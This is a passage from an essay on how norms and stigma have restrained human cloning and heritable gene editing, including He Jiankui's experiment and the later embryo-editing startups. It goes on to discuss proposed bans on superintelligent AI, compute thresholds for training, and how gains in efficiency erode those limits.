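Danger must be a large part of why humans haven't been cloned. At the rates of the more successful monkey series, one birth would take about 40 embryos, ten surrogate mothers and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Each embryo also needs at least one donated egg. Few doctors would put women through this, and a client who wanted a healthy child could not be confident of getting one. The two monkeys cloned from adult cells died, which matters because most imagined customers want to clone someone who has already been born. In 2019 the same Chinese institute reported five clones of a young living monkey, but it needed more than 300 embryos. Danger doesn't deter everybody, though. A Chinese scientist went ahead with gene editing of embryos in 2018 despite serious risks to the children, and NPR's *This startup wants to prove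 gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes American companies that hope to follow.

Cloning is also the best option for few people. Since the early 1990s doctors have been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which lets many of the men Antinori and Zavos might have wanted as clients have a genetic child. Donated eggs and sperm help most of the rest. Cloning would still appeal to people who can't produce any eggs or sperm and refuse a donor, and to parents who have lost a child. Those parents would get a different child with the same genes. Greely would like to think that the public has understood this, but he doubts it.

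Research cloning became less attractive to scientists after 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. He and others did the same with human cells the following year. These induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells) can match the patient without requiring eggs or embryos. With less reason to pursue research cloning, fewer people now practice the skills needed to clone a human. This explains why experts would be scarce better than it explains why clients would be.

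Law clearly deters some people, as it did in West Virginia. But a determined cloner could look for a country without a ban, and Greely points out that the laws had barely changed since people were boasting of their plans. The threat of prosecution therefore can't explain why the boasting stopped. General disapproval can't easily explain it either, since it was at least as vocal in 1997 as in 2020. More likely, the boasts stopped attracting publicity. Seed had become famous just by announcing a plan, but Hwang's fraud and Clonaid's failure to show the babies it claimed to have cloned had made reporters suspicious, and after 2013 people could reasonably ask to see the embryos. Gene editing had also replaced cloning as the frightening new technology.

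Fear of professional ruin best explains why the people with the right skills held back. They work in universities and hospitals, and they depend on grants, ethics approval and publication in journals. A scientist who put a cloned embryo into a woman would probably lose access to all of these. Most of those who announced that they would clone someone had much less to lose. They were a physicist outside the field, a religious movement and two men already known for courting controversy. In terms of the earlier inequality, the stigma was heavier for people who could have done the work than for those who couldn't. But this explanation is inferred from who spoke up and who kept quiet, since no capable scientist has said publicly that they would have made a cloned child if their career had allowed it.

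These explanations can all be true. If few people want clones and each birth would endanger many women, even a moderate stigma is enough to stop a respectable laboratory.

### Pets and polo ponies

Commercial animal cloning gives some idea of what might happen if the stigma were weaker. Several companies clone dogs, cats and livestock, and Greely says they survive despite small markets. ViaGen, a Texas company, charges about $50,000 for a dog or cat and about $85,000 for a horse. Cloners around the world had produced more than 1,500 dogs by 2022. The singer Barbra Streisand has spoken openly about cloning her dog, and this does not seem to have hurt her reputation.

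Many people who pay to clone a dog want back the one they lost, as a grieving parent might want back a child, and they pay even though the clone is a different animal that has to be trained from scratch. This is evidence against the idea that human cloning is absent simply because demand is small. A few hundred customers a year might be enough to sustain a business, and surely that many rich or desperate people would consider cloning a person.

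The comparison isn't quite fair, because a company can accept failures with animals that no clinic could accept with women and babies. The first cloned dog needed 123 surrogate mothers. Methods have improved since then, but dogs still miscarry and some puppies are born with defects. Human surrogates also cost far more. In the United States a single surrogate pregnancy often costs over $100,000, so with three pregnancies for each birth, a cloned child might cost several hundred thousand dollars, not counting egg donors, failed transfers and lawyers. That would be too expensive for most grieving parents, but not for the billionaires Greely mentions.

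Horses better illustrate how rules affect demand. Polo allows clones to compete, and the Argentine player Adolfo Cambiaso rode six clones of the same mare in a championship final in 2016. One of her clones had sold for about $800,000 in 2010. Thoroughbred racing involves much more money, but its registries refuse clones and unregistered horses can't enter the races, so breeders have almost no reason to clone a champion. The lack of demand for clones in racing therefore doesn't show that breeders would not want them if the rules allowed them.

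A fertility clinic that openly offered human cloning would risk losing its license and its other patients, so investors have had little reason to find out how many clients it would attract. Sceptics' claim that demand is low may therefore be partly a guess, because the norm has kept a market from opening.

### Attempts since 2020

No credible report of an attempt to produce a cloned child has appeared since Greely wrote. An attempt could have gone unnoticed, since a cloned child looks like any other child, the parents might prefer secrecy, and a failed transfer would leave little trace. But a scientist who wanted fame would have to announce a success and allow tests.

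Several people used the word "clone" in 2026 for something other than a cloned baby. In July the American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who spends heavily on trying not to age, announced that he had cloned himself. The Express Tribune's *Bryan Johnson claims he has 'cloned' himself using stem cells* (2026) reports that he later clarified that "baby Bryan" was a collection of iPS cells. The experts cited by Prada (2026), in *Everything We Know About Bryan Johnson’s ‘Clone’ and the Stem Cell Science*, also said the "clone" was reprogrammed stem cells, which nobody can grow into a baby.

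A South Korean company, Clonell Therapeutics, proposes to make cloned human embryos. Its press release *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026) promotes cloned cells as a treatment for 34 diseases and for aging itself, but nothing in it shows that the treatments work. The company's chief scientist, Hyo-Sang Lee, belonged to the Oregon team that succeeded in 2013, so he has some of the skills a human cloner would need. But the company stresses that it will take cells from the embryo after seven days and will never transfer an embryo to a surrogate. It evidently thinks that the word "cloning" attracts customers but that producing a cloned person would drive them away.

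The most unusual case is R3 Bio, an American startup backed by a billionaire. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* summarizes an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, which reported that a founder of the company had pitched investors on growing cloned human bodies without brains, so that aging people could one day have their own brains transplanted into them. The company said any allegation that it intended to create human clones was "categorically false" and that it was working on monkey organs. One of its founders added that the team reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions". José Cibelli, a cloning researcher at Michigan State University, saw many obstacles, including the law, safety, the "yuck factor" and the lack of an artificial womb, which means a woman would have to carry an abnormal fetus.

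If R3 Bio did make the pitch, somebody had thought of a way around one of the main objections to cloning, concern for the child. A body that could never be conscious couldn't suffer from an identity crisis or from parents' unfair expectations. Low-yield nuclear warheads similarly weaken the case against nuclear use. Most people would probably find brainless bodies more revolting than cloned babies, which suggests that the feeling against cloning doesn't rest only on concern for the child.

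### Whether anyone resisted temptation

Human cloning doesn't clearly pass any part of the earlier test of ability, expected gain and restraint because of the norm. The ability probably exists but is unproven. A few laboratories have been able to make cloned human embryos since 2013, and the work on monkeys suggests that enough attempts would produce a baby. Before 2013 nobody could make even the embryos, so the first 16 years of restraint after Dolly are almost no evidence of whether anyone was tempted.

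The expected gain is the weakest part of the case. The pet trade and the laboratory in West Virginia show that some people would pay, but a scientist with the right skills would have risked a career for a small and uncertain market, with a good chance of producing a dead or damaged child. A few people were probably tempted, but almost nobody strongly. It is uncertain whether the norm stopped those few, because none of them has left evidence like the Army's laser contract. A canceled plan at a fertility clinic, or a capable scientist's account of turning down a rich client, would be better evidence than another twenty years without a clone.

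## Gene-edited babies and what a violation does to a norm

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had altered. His work broke the norm against editing the genes of a future child, which is similar to the norm against cloning humans. Nobody has shown that they cloned a human, so we can learn from gene editing, but not from cloning, what happens to a norm after a capable person breaks it.

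### How heritable editing works

Most gene editing in medicine changes body cells, such as a patient's blood cells, and the change dies with the patient. Heritable editing (also called germline editing) changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the resulting child can pass the change on to descendants. The usual tool is CRISPR-Cas9, which scientists adapted in 2012 from a bacterial defense against viruses. A guide molecule finds a matching stretch of DNA, and a protein attached to the guide cuts both strands. The cell repairs the cut but often adds or loses a few letters of DNA, which can disable a gene.

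Scientists worry most that the protein may cut DNA in the wrong place, or that the edit may take hold in only some of the embryo's cells, a fault known as mosaicism. A doctor can remove a few cells and test them, but they may differ from the cells left behind, and testing every cell would destroy the embryo. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, are more accurate because they change DNA letters without cutting both strands. But no laboratory test can fully show how an edited child will develop.

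Most couples with a genetic disease in the family have an alternative to editing, because doctors can test embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF) and transfer only healthy ones. If one parent carries a single copy of a mutation that is enough to cause a disease, each embryo has a 50 percent chance of not inheriting it. With n embryos, the chance that at least one does not inherit the mutation is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ, or about 97 percent for five embryos. Some couples produce too few embryos for these odds to help. In rare cases every embryo will inherit the disease, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis. These couples have the strongest medical case for editing.

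### A prohibition with conditions

In 2015 a team led by Huang Junjiu at Sun Yat-sen University in China became the first to edit human embryos, using abnormal ones that could not have become children. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), *Nature* and *Science* rejected the team's paper, and most Western scientists disapproved of the work. That December, American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit on gene editing in Washington.

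The summit's organizers set out the norm in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015). They wrote that it would be irresponsible to make a child by germline editing "unless and until" scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They wanted research on edited embryos to continue as long as nobody used one to start a pregnancy, and wanted to revisit the prohibition regularly.

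This is a conditional prohibition, which forbids an act until certain conditions are met, whereas an absolute prohibition forbids the act however safe it becomes. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 is nearly absolute, since it bans deliberate changes to the genome of a person's descendants, with no exception for safe techniques. It binds only the countries that have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not ratified it, but they have their own laws.

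Most scientific and medical bodies preferred conditions to a permanent ban. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of their statements, found that most opposed heritable editing "at the current time". In February 2017 a committee of the US academies went further. According to the National Academies' *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), the committee thought countries could permit trials for serious diseases if researchers met seven criteria, including that the parents had no reasonable alternative and that there was a plan to follow the children and their descendants for generations. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* called this a "striking departure" from the laws of dozens of countries. The center campaigns against heritable editing, but it was right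 that the committee had moved the discussion from whether to edit children to when to do it.

National laws were uneven. The US Congress had barred the FDA from using its funds to review research on embryos with heritable changes. No trial can lawfully start without the FDA's permission, so this works as a ban, but Congress must renew it every year. Chinese ethical guidelines from 2003 forbade heritable editing, but Zou and colleagues note that the guidelines set no specific punishment. Soni (2024), in *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, writes that China had no law against gene editing.

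### What He Jiankui did

He Jiankui studied in the United States, returned to China in 2012 to work at a university in Shenzhen, and founded a DNA-sequencing company. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies* (Cohen, 2019) is the fullest account of his experiment. In March 2017, weeks after the American committee published its criteria, He Jiankui applied to a hospital's ethics committee for approval. His application compared the project with IVF, which had won a Nobel Prize. Seven people appeared to have signed it, but the hospital later said that its committee had never met about the project and that it suspected forgery.

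He Jiankui planned to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. He recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV that drugs kept under control. Doctors could already wash the virus out of the sperm, so the edit did nothing to keep a father from infecting his child. It could only protect the child from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in simpler ways.

The first two couples discussed the consent forms with He Jiankui and a junior colleague in a 50-minute meeting. One form said the technique might produce a baby "naturally immunized against AIDS". *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs*, a medical review, puts the treatment and allowances offered to the parents at $40,000. It also criticizes the team for failing to explain the technical terms or suggest other ways to prevent HIV.

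The results were poor even by the experiment's own standard. He Jiankui's data showed that one twin still had a working copy of CCR5, so she could catch HIV. Both twins had new mutations that nobody had studied in a human being, rather than the natural one that makes some people resistant. A second woman in the trial was already pregnant when he announced the twins, and Chinese state media later reported that she had given birth to a third edited child. He Jiankui has since said that all three children are healthy, but no independent doctor has published an examination of them.

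In public, He Jiankui had supported the norm. At a meeting in California in early 2017, he said that making gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". That July, after his trial had started, he warned a conference in New York that a single failure could destroy the field. But unlike the Soviet leaders who hid their biological weapons program, he planned to publish a paper and give an interview. Because he expected exposure to bring him honor, stigma could not deter him.

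### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what he was doing before the news broke. Many of them disapproved. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, told him he was "risking the health of the child" and, when He Jiankui reported a pregnancy, asked not to be kept informed. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford University, said he had advised against the experiment and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. In early 2018, He Jiankui told Matthew Porteus, a Stanford pediatrician who had helped write the American criteria of 2017, that an ethics committee had approved the plan. Porteus spent at least half an hour explaining why it was wrong.

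None of these men is known to have reported He Jiankui to a regulator or to his university. Porteus assumed he had talked him out of the experiment. "In retrospect, I could have raised a hue and cry," Porteus says in the Associated Press article *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018). Stanford later cleared Porteus, Quake and the ethicist William Hurlbut, who had also tried to dissuade He Jiankui.

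If 60 people each had an independent 5 percent chance of reporting the experiment, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. But they shared many reasons to keep quiet. Kofler (2019) notes in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* that some said they had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. Greely (2019) adds in *How Should Science Respond to CRISPR'd Babies?* that scientists are used to keeping one another's unpublished work secret, and that informers risk lawsuits and the loss of colleagues. Porteus said he had not known where to report his concerns. Some people on the list learned of the project only after a woman was pregnant, when a report could no longer prevent the experiment.

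The silence shows that peers can disapprove of a violation without enforcing the norm. He Jiankui's critics held the norm, and some expressed it forcefully, but they kept their objections private, and journals, funders and employers can punish only what they hear about. Bill Joy hoped that scientists would report violations, but this case suggests that few will unless they have somewhere to report and some protection when they do. Greely favors a duty to report certain kinds of research, with immunity from lawsuits for people who act in good faith, though he expects that many complaints would come from jealous rivals. Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) called for an international reporting system in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*.

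### The punishment

The trial became known because He Jiankui had entered it in a public Chinese registry, where a reporter for *MIT Technology Review* found it. The story appeared on 26 November 2018, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong. More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement that called the research "crazy", and his university said it had not known about the research. When he spoke at the summit two days after the story appeared, its chairman, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, told him that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself.

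The university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that two colleagues received lighter sentences. The crime was practicing medicine without a license, which Soni says was the only charge available. China then changed its laws to fill this gap. A new civil code in 2020 limited research with human genes and embryos, and an amendment to the criminal law that December made it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

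Greely argued that scientists should add their own punishment, with colleagues shunning He Jiankui and journals refusing his papers, so that no ambitious scientist would see such an experiment as "anything but a suicidal career move". He cited Martin Cline, an American who tried gene therapy on two patients in 1980 without his university's approval and whose career never recovered. The Associated Press pairs Cline with Robert Edwards, whom many people denounced in 1978 after the birth of the first IVF baby, but who later won a Nobel Prize for the work. People may forgive a violation if it leads to healthy babies and a treatment that many others want, so He Jiankui had some reason to think his work would eventually be accepted, as Edwards's was.

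He has not been completely excluded either. After leaving prison in 2022, he opened a new laboratory in Beijing, and in 2023 he proposed research on editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease.

### What people condemned

The organizers of the Hong Kong summit condemned how He Jiankui carried out his experiment more than the idea of editing a child. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) lists four faults: an inadequate medical reason, a poorly designed study, a failure to protect the participants and a lack of transparency. A careful scientist with a better reason could avoid all of them. The organizers also wrote that germline editing "could become acceptable in the future", and that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Greely complained that the organizers no longer asked for broad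 societal consensus.

Other critics would object to heritable editing even if the technique improved. Some think it is wrong to alter the human species deliberately, and others fear that rich parents would use it to buy advantages for their children.

Americans' views on editing babies' genes seem to depend heavily on the purpose. In a Pew survey in spring 2018, 72 percent thought it appropriate to change a baby's genes to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 19 percent thought it appropriate to make the baby more intelligent. In December 2018, after the news about the twins, the Associated Press and NORC found that about seven in ten Americans favored editing to prevent an incurable or fatal disease. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it gives no sign that the scandal turned the public against medical editing. But when Pew asked in 2021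 about widespread use to reduce babies' risk of serious disease, only 30 percent thought it would be good for society, 30 percent thought it would be bad, and most of the rest were unsure.

### The dispute over a moratorium

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making gene-edited children. They included Eric Lander, who led a large American genetics institute; two of the inventors of CRISPR editing; and Paul Berg, who had organized the 1974 pause in genetic engineering. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) reports that they suggested governments promise not to allow it for about five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in an international discussion and had broad support at home. The head of the US National Institutes of Health endorsed the proposal.

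Baltimore, who had worked with Berg on the Asilomar conference, agreed that gene-editing children was not yet safe or medically justified, but saw no need for a moratorium. He thought the disagreement was over wording. The London geneticist Helen O'Neill said national laws already amounted to a global ban, and worried that a formal moratorium could cause useful research to lose funding. Jin-Soo Kim, a South Korean scientist, thought investigating and punishing He Jiankui would deter others more effectively. Greely considered the proposal partly political theater, because earlier statements had already forbidden the practice until certain conditions were met.

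But the two kinds of rule are not equally easy to apply. He Jiankui told one of the authors of the 2017 criteria, the law professor Alta Charo, that he had "complied with all the criteria". This was plainly false, since washing the sperm was a reasonable alternative. Even so, anyone who heard of his plans had to judge whether the medical need was good enough, whereas under a moratorium they would only have had to ask whether he meant to start a pregnancy. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, argues that scientific leaders helped to bring about the experiment by not drawing a clear enough line. (Greely counts him among those who had talked with He Jiankui about embryo editing beforehand.)

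Charo replied by asking whether anyone could believe that a moratorium would have stopped He Jiankui. It probably wouldn't have, but it might have led some of the 60 people who knew about his work to speak up, because a clear prohibition gives potential informers a definite violation to report.

Lander admitted that nobody could legally force a country to comply. "You can enforce by international opprobrium," he said, which means by stigma. Governments never adopted the moratorium.

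### From Moscow to Pretoria

The norm was tested again within months. In June 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said that he wanted to implant embryos with an edited CCR5 gene. He soon turned to couples in which both partners were deaf because of the same recessive mutation. All their children would inherit the deafness, so he had a stronger case than He Jiankui that there was no alternative to editing. That left the question of whether deafness is a serious enough disease to justify the risk, which Rebrikov thought the parents should decide. In October the Russian health ministry called such work premature. Rebrikov had said that he would not proceed without approval, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

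Rebrikov comes closer to passing the earlier test of resisted temptation than anyone in the history of human cloning did. He had the skills and a fertility clinic to work in, he said publicly that he wanted to make gene-edited babies, and he stopped. But he stopped because he lacked official permission. International disapproval mattered mainly because it gave Russian officials a reason to refuse.

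In 2021 an expert committee that the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up after the Hong Kong summit published a framework for governing gene editing. It also recommended a registry of research and a confidential way to report illegal or unsafe experiments. The WHO can't compel countries to adopt either. Another commission, convened by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, concluded in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) that once a safe and effective method existed, each country should decide for itself after an informed public debate. This is a weaker requirement than the broad consensus the 2015 summit had demanded. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted", as Zou and colleagues note.

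The third summit, in London in 2023, was firmer. WNYC's *Ethical concerns temper optimism about gene-editing for human diseases* quotes the organizers' conclusion that heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time". The organizers thought the methods still made too many mistakes and wanted a broad debate before anyone went ahead. In May 2025 two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members mostly develop treatments that edit body cells, and would suffer if another scandal turned the public against gene editing in general.

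| Year | Who | Position on making edited children | What could end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Organizers of the first summit | Irresponsible for now | Safety and broad societal consensus |
| 2017 | Committee of the US academies | Countries could permit trials | Meeting seven criteria |
| 2018 | Organizers of the second summit | Irresponsible for now | Less risk, a compelling need and strict oversight |
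| 2019 | Lander and 17 others | No country should allow it for about five years | Time, then public notice, discussion and support at home |
| 2023 | Organizers of the third summit | Unacceptable for now | Safety, public debate and proper governance |
| 2024 | Chinese ethics guidelines | Irresponsible and not allowed | Safety, broad consensus and strict supervision |
| 2025 | Cell and gene therapy groups | Ten-year moratorium | Time |

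None of these groups proposed a permanent ban. National laws, as written, are stricter. Zou and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which found that 70 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. They detect a friendlier tone towards innovation in China's 2024 guidelines, but the conditions closely follow those of 2015, and the new criminal law still applies.

South Africa has come closest to an official change of attitude. Zou and colleagues describe the research guidelines that its health department issued in May 2024 as more encouraging towards heritable editing than those of other countries. Some South African legal scholars had earlier proposed that the country regulate the practice instead of banning it, and let parents choose once the technique was safe. But the country's National Health Act bans manipulating genetic material to achieve "the reproduction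 of a human being". Soni explains that this phrase could mean human reproduction in general, which would make heritable editing illegal, or only the copying of a person, which would not. Guidelines can't override an act of parliament, so they don't settle whether heritable editing is legal.

### The companies

Companies have recently begun to pursue embryo editing openly. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three American startups that reporters identified in 2025: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who used to edit embryos at a university in Oregon, told Undark that for years he had seen no sign of anyone wanting to take the work towards patients, and then several companies suddenly wanted to.

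Preventive, based in San Francisco, is the best funded of the companies whose finances are known. It has raised $30 million, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of British and American reporting. Its backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, his husband Oliver Mulherin, and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it doesn't currently plan to implant embryos and will publish its results, good or bad, before considering any trial.

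Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. One of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in New York. The company announced that it would do only research, work only in the United States and have independent ethical oversight. NPR visited its laboratory that September and found scientists testing gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Tie hopes to produce enough evidence of safety to persuade Congress to lift the restriction on the FDA. She had a personal relationship with He Jiankui after his release from prison, but says he has no part in the company.

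Two of Origin's investors, Nicole Ezra and her husband, Asaf, also want to be its customers. Nicole has an inherited condition that fills the intestine with growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. The couple have used IVF to look for embryos without the mutation, but the pregnancy from the one healthy embryo they obtained ended in a miscarriage. They gave Origin three affected embryos for research. Choosing an unaffected embryo, the usual alternative to editing, has so far failed for them, which makes their wish for editing much easier to defend than He Jiankui's experiment.

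There are probably too few such couples to support several companies. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies' real business is improving babies. Tie denies this about Origin. But the market for healthier or cleverer children could be far larger than the market for preventing rare diseases. Harrington estimated in 2024 that editing an embryo could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, whereas gene therapies for people already born often cost millions. The temptation to edit embryos therefore seems greater than the temptation to clone people ever was.

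Nobody is publicly known to have produced another gene-edited child since 2019, and no country has approved a trial. Charo now worries about "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open where the rules are weakest. He Jiankui had already considered this in 2017, when he asked a consultant to find investors for a medical tourism company in China or Thailand.

### Whether the violation strengthened the norm

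There is a good case that the norm survived the violation. He Jiankui was fired and imprisoned, and China replaced vague guidelines with a criminal law. Russian officials refused Rebrikov within a year, and the American companies promise restraint even while they raise money. Editing embryos is much easier than building a nuclear weapon, and there are a great many IVF clinics. Yet no other case has become known in seven years, which is better than one might expect from the earlier arithmetic on the number of capable actors. The scandal also gave people who want to edit body cells a reason to police the field. The British biologist Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired He Jiankui's session in Hong Kong, told NPR that he fears Origin will rush, make a mistake and set everyone back.

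On the other reading, the norm was only ever "not until it is safe", and it will weaken as the technique improves. Improvement makes editing more attractive to parents and investors and removes the main reason to condemn it. An absolute prohibition would not weaken in this way, because its supporters don't base their objection on the danger.

Laboratory research has already gone through this change. The experiment that *Nature* and *Science* rejected in 2015 was followed by more than ten published ones within five years, and Zou and colleagues say the controversy over such work has disappeared in many countries. Jennifer Doudna, another inventor of CRISPR editing, told Cohen that germline editing became inevitable once somebody used the tool on human embryos. That is too strong, since research cloning has not led to cloned children. But the embryo-editing companies say they have a large group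 of patients waiting for the next step, which cloning researchers did not have.

The first reading better describes how people have behaved since 2018, while the second describes what most scientists believe. The punishment made a reckless experiment much less attractive, but it did little to deter a well-funded company that does its animal studies, chooses a terrible disease and asks permission. Most of the scientists who condemned He Jiankui never meant to rule out that kind of project, and in 2015 they asked for the research that could satisfy their first condition.

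The second condition, broad societal consensus, is harder for a company to meet, but scientific bodies have applied it inconsistently. If they drop it, the norm will depend almost entirely on safety, and a company could argue that it had met the safety standard before anyone had seen an edited child grow up. If a clinic abroad then produced a healthy edited child for parents like the Ezras, many people might see the doctor as another Robert Edwards.

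## What a taboo on frontier AI development would have to forbid

Laws against cloned or gene-edited babies can forbid a single step, placing the embryo in a womb. Training an AI system has no equivalent step. A company that trains a somewhat more capable model each year might eventually make a dangerous one without doing anything new. People who want to forbid superintelligence therefore have to decide which earlier activity to forbid. They have proposed limits based on how much computation goes into training a system, what the system can do, or what its makers are trying to build.

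### The drafts

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from November 2025, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, perhaps for decades. People could keep using existing systems. The draft uses all three kinds of line. It defines superintelligence by its capabilities, as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and forbids members from even trying to build it, but inspectors would mainly check how much computation developers use. MIRI describes the draft's numbers as guesses and accepts that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

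In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

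The Standard reports that individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies would risk a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plans, compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison may help to stigmatize superintelligence by putting it in the same category as the bomb.

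The bill is unlikely to pass soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance in a Republican Congress. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, but that both versions of the bill were still in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and President Trump could veto whatever passed. The British MP Alex Sobel also introduced a bill in September 2026, but bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

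### A limit on computation

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations, called floating-point operations, on specialized chips. More operations generally produce a more capable model, so people drafting limits use the total as a rough measure of danger. Their main limits differ by a factor of 100. The highest is in a 2025 Senate bill described in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill would require government testing of the largest models but would not halt development.

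| Operations used in training | What the number marks |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring above this |
| 10²³ | MIRI's limit on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's limit on training new models |
| About 4 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model |
| About 5 × 10²⁴ | gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model |
| 10²⁵ | The Sanders–Casar bill pauses development from here up |
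| 10²⁶ | S. 2938 requires federal testing above this |

The two models in the table date from 2025 and are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. MIRI's limit would have prevented both models, but the American pause would not have affected them.

Outsiders can check a limit on computation because large training runs need so many chips. MIRI's draft would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster of that size could finish a run of 10²² operations in a week or two, but a forbidden run of 10²⁴ would take two years at full speed and longer in practice, since chips rarely run that fast.

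A count of operations can't distinguish a general reasoning system from a very large model that only predicts the weather. Under MIRI's draft, specialized systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt, so somebody would have to judge what a system is for as well as count operations. The American pause, as The Standard describes it, would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a covered system while it lasted. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous fault. The sponsors presumably don't intend that, since they want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

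### How efficiency erodes the limit

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If developers need g times fewer operations each year, a capability that now takes C operations will take only T after

log(C/T) / log(g) years.

MIRI's draft uses a historical estimate of 3 for g. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) The range makes an enormous difference:

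| Change | 3 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| A capability that takes 10²⁵ operations comes to need only 10²⁴ | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| The same capability comes to need only 10²² | 6.3 years | 20 months |
| The safe size of an unmonitored cluster falls from 16 chips to one | 2.5 years | 8 months |

By the last row, inspectors would have to look for individual chips, and next they would have to look for ordinary home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Developers could also get around a fixed limit by linking many small clusters over the internet, or by letting a finished model work on each problem for longer, which can improve its answers without more training.

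MIRI's draft responds by restricting research as well. Members would prohibit work that makes general AI more capable or undermines the inspections. Monitored training runs could use only techniques from an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The draft acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Its best argument is that progress can come in jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years of ordinary progress at once.

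The prohibition would also be hardest to enforce on research. A better training method may begin as a few lines of mathematics, and someone can work on it without a large data center. MIRI's draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them and protect informers. Police could watch a group that small, but it would be hard for a norm to restrain everyone in it. If each of 10,000 people independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63 percent. Most violations would achieve little, but one published paper could weaken the limit for everyone.

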